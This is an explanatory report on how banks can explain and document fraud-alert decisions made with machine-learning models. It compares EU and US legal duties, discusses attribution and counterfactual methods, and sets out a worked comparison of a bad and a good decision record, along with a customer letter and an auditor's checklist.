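Duties to US bank supervisors changed on 17 April 2026, when three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional models and AI that isn't generative or agentic, so it includes recurrent fraud models.

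The new guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance recommends testing a model before use, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, monitoring it, documenting it, and having independent experts challenge it. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one possible way to check a model's design. An attribution study like the one that revealed the age effect could serve this purpose, but the guidance doesn't require an explanation for each alert.

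### Which explanation meets which duty

| Duty | Owed to | Attribution list | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | Person affected | No ruling by the Court of Justice; bare numbers are probably too hard to understand | A national court may accept it |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Loan applicant | Undecided | Undecided |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | Undecided; doesn't describe the system's role | Undecided; doesn't describe the system's role |
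| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Enforced by regulators | Can help with oversight but isn't enough | Can help with oversight but isn't enough |
| US credit laws | Loan applicant | Can help to identify the reasons, if accurate | Doesn't replace the reasons |
| US model-risk guidance | Bank supervisors | Optional evidence | Optional evidence |

National courts have disagreed about how specific an explanation must be. Górski reports that a Dutch appeal court and an Austrian court required only the general weights a system gives its factors. The Court of Justice has since required explanations to show people which of their own data the system used, so giving only general weights would now be risky. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, by the consumer federation BEUC, asks the EU for clear guidelines on Article 86, which suggests that what the article requires is still unsettled.

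### Is a technical explanation a "regulatory fiction"?

Górski, a researcher at the universities of Warsaw and Toruń, argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply with the law on paper without helping anyone. He says developers designed explanation methods for their own needs, such as finding faults. Consumers need to know what they can do and how to challenge a decision, and weights or attributions don't tell them. In studies he cites, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret passages that a method had marked as important.

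Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score with a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge may rely on the expert, but she has to set out the facts, the relevant law and the steps that lead to her conclusion. Her judgment can't just report that the expert decided, and nobody expects her to describe what went on in her brain. He thinks the right to an explanation should be read as a right to this kind of justification.

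*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives the argument some support, since the Court refused to accept a formula as an explanation. But the Court also suggested that it might be enough to state how different data would have changed the result, and a technical method can produce such a statement directly. A refused applicant who learns that a smaller loan would have been approved can act on that information. Górski also doesn't test whether consumers do better with legal justifications, which can be long and evasive too.

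Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) are more optimistic about technical methods. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, they rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, and weighted the ratings by what each article of the Act seems to require. SHAP had the highest average for Article 86, 0.80, based on scores of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity. Applying their formula to their ratings gives 0.67 for DiCE, a counterfactual method, and 0.46 for a surrogate tree.

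The ratings are judgements. ChatGPT produced the first set, and the researchers revised every score after checking the literature. They say that a high score doesn't prove compliance. SHAP's good rating for faithfulness assumes exact values, and its rating for stability wouldn't carry over to TimeSHAP on long histories, where estimates varied widely between runs. None of the ratings measures whether the affected person could use the explanation to contest the decision. Counterfactuals score lower than SHAP, although a counterfactual is the only example the Court of Justice has given of an explanation that might be enough.

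Günther and colleagues offer a better reply to Górski, because they accept that people misread explanations. They propose an "explanation card" that states what a reader may conclude. One card, based on old data, tells a refused loan applicant to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this works for any larger amount, provided she doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job could alter the result. Their card for SHAP shows a doctor how much the prediction could change if a patient's age were different. If the range is very wide, the doctor can see that the attributions are a poor guide to the effect of age.

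The loan card explains a decision tree, whose branches show exactly which inputs lead to each output. For a recurrent network, the bank can usually report only the results for values it has tested, for example that the network raised no alert at 450, 500 or 550 euros. A card also leaves out what the analyst did after the alert. A bank therefore needs a carefully worded account of the model and a separate account of the decision.

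### What to record, and when

Software should store the technical entries when the alert occurs: the exact history the model received, the model version, the score and the threshold. The analysts in the fraud trials spent about a minute on most payments, so they wouldn't have time to copy all this by hand.

For an attribution, the record needs to include the software version and all the TimeSHAP settings, and it should state whether the values are exact or estimated. If they are estimated, the record also needs to include their spread over several runs. It should give the results for two baselines, both chosen in advance.

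For each counterfactual, the record should include the changed history and the score that the original model gave it. It should keep rejected counterfactuals too, because an auditor may think of one of them and wonder whether anyone tried it. It should also show when the analyst opened each explanation, so that nobody later lists among her reasons an explanation she hadn't seen when she decided.

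The analyst writes the remaining entries. She records what she learned from outside the model and how she learned it, and what she decided and why, including any reason for overriding the recommendation. She should do this before she knows how the case turned out. In the last entry, she tells the customer how to correct the data or ask for a review, and names a reviewer who wasn't involved in the first decision.

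### Two records of the same alert

Suppose two analysts handle the alert from the worked case. The first blocks the account without calling anyone. The second holds the transfer and phones the customer, who confirms it.

| Entry | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model | None | Password change 11:00, login from new device 11:10, transfer of 1,800 euros 14:00. Copy of the input stored. Model version 7.2 |
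| Score and threshold | 0.85 | 0.85 against a threshold of 0.50. In the bank's last check, 85 of 100 accounts with such scores were stolen |
| Attributions | Password change 0.342, login 0.042, transfer 0.417 | Same figures, with average events as the baseline. Exact values from all eight coalitions, no pruning; a repeat run gave the same result. With the reference customer as the baseline: 0.625, 0.050, 0.075. timeshap 1.0.4. Opened at 14:07 |
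| Counterfactuals | None | Rejected: password change 24 hours before the transfer, score 0.58, still an alert. Accepted: transfer of 500 euros from a known device, score 0.31, no alert. The smaller amount alone gives 0.44, so the device change is unnecessary. Run after the decision |
| Evidence the model did not see | None | Call at 14:15 to the number on file before the password change. The customer described his new phone, the password reset and the deposit to his landlord before the analyst mentioned them |
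| Decision and reasons | Blocked because the password change and the transfer produced a high score | Held at 14:05, released at 14:25 against the recommendation. After the call, the estimated probability of theft is about 6 per cent, and blocking is cheaper only above 10 per cent |
| Review | None | Customer told about the hold and how to request a review by a second analyst |

Every figure in the bad record is correct, but its reason for the block only restates the score, so the record doesn't show that the analyst considered anything else. If the customer argued that the bank had in effect automated the decision, this record would help him.

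In the good record, the attributions pointed to the password change, so the analyst checked the alert without using any contact details that a thief could have altered since. She released the money because of the customer's answer. The bank also has to keep the evidence behind the estimate of 6 per cent. If a thief had also taken over the phone number, the release would turn out to be a mistake, but the record would still show what the analyst knew and why she acted.

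### What to tell the customer

The customer doesn't need the whole record. The bank could write to him:

> We held your transfer of 1,800 euros for 20 minutes today. Our automated check flagged it because it came three hours after your password was changed. An employee called you on the number we already had and released the money when you confirmed the transfer. If any of this is wrong, or you think we should not have held it, you can reply to this message, and a different employee will review the decision.

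The letter doesn't list the new device as a reason, because the model would have raised an alert even without that login. But if the customer asks which of his data the model used, the answer has to include the device.

The letter also leaves out that a transfer of 500 euros would not have triggered an alert. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving counterfactuals to the person affected but warns that they can reveal how to game a system. If the law entitled the customer to more detail and the bank claimed it was a trade secret, the bank would have to give the counterfactual to the authority or court.

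### What an auditor should check

An auditor can start by running the stored history through the stored model, which should give 0.85 again. Rerunning the eight coalitions should reproduce the attributions. She should also rerun the counterfactuals, including the rejected one. A different result in any of these checks suggests the record names the wrong model version or leaves out a setting.

To test the decision itself, she needs evidence from other systems, such as the telephone log and the date when the bank first stored the number. If the bank had stored the number only an hour before the call, the customer's confirmation would prove very little. She should also ask whether 85 per cent of accounts with such scores are still stolen, who approved the threshold, and how the bank arrived at the estimate of 6 per cent.

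Some problems show up only when an auditor compares many records. If every analyst gives the same reason in the same words, they may be copying it. If analysts almost never override the model, the auditor should find out whether they have the time and authority to disagree with it. The auditor's sample should include blocks and releases that nobody complained about. Otherwise, a bank that writes careful records only after complaints will look better than it is.
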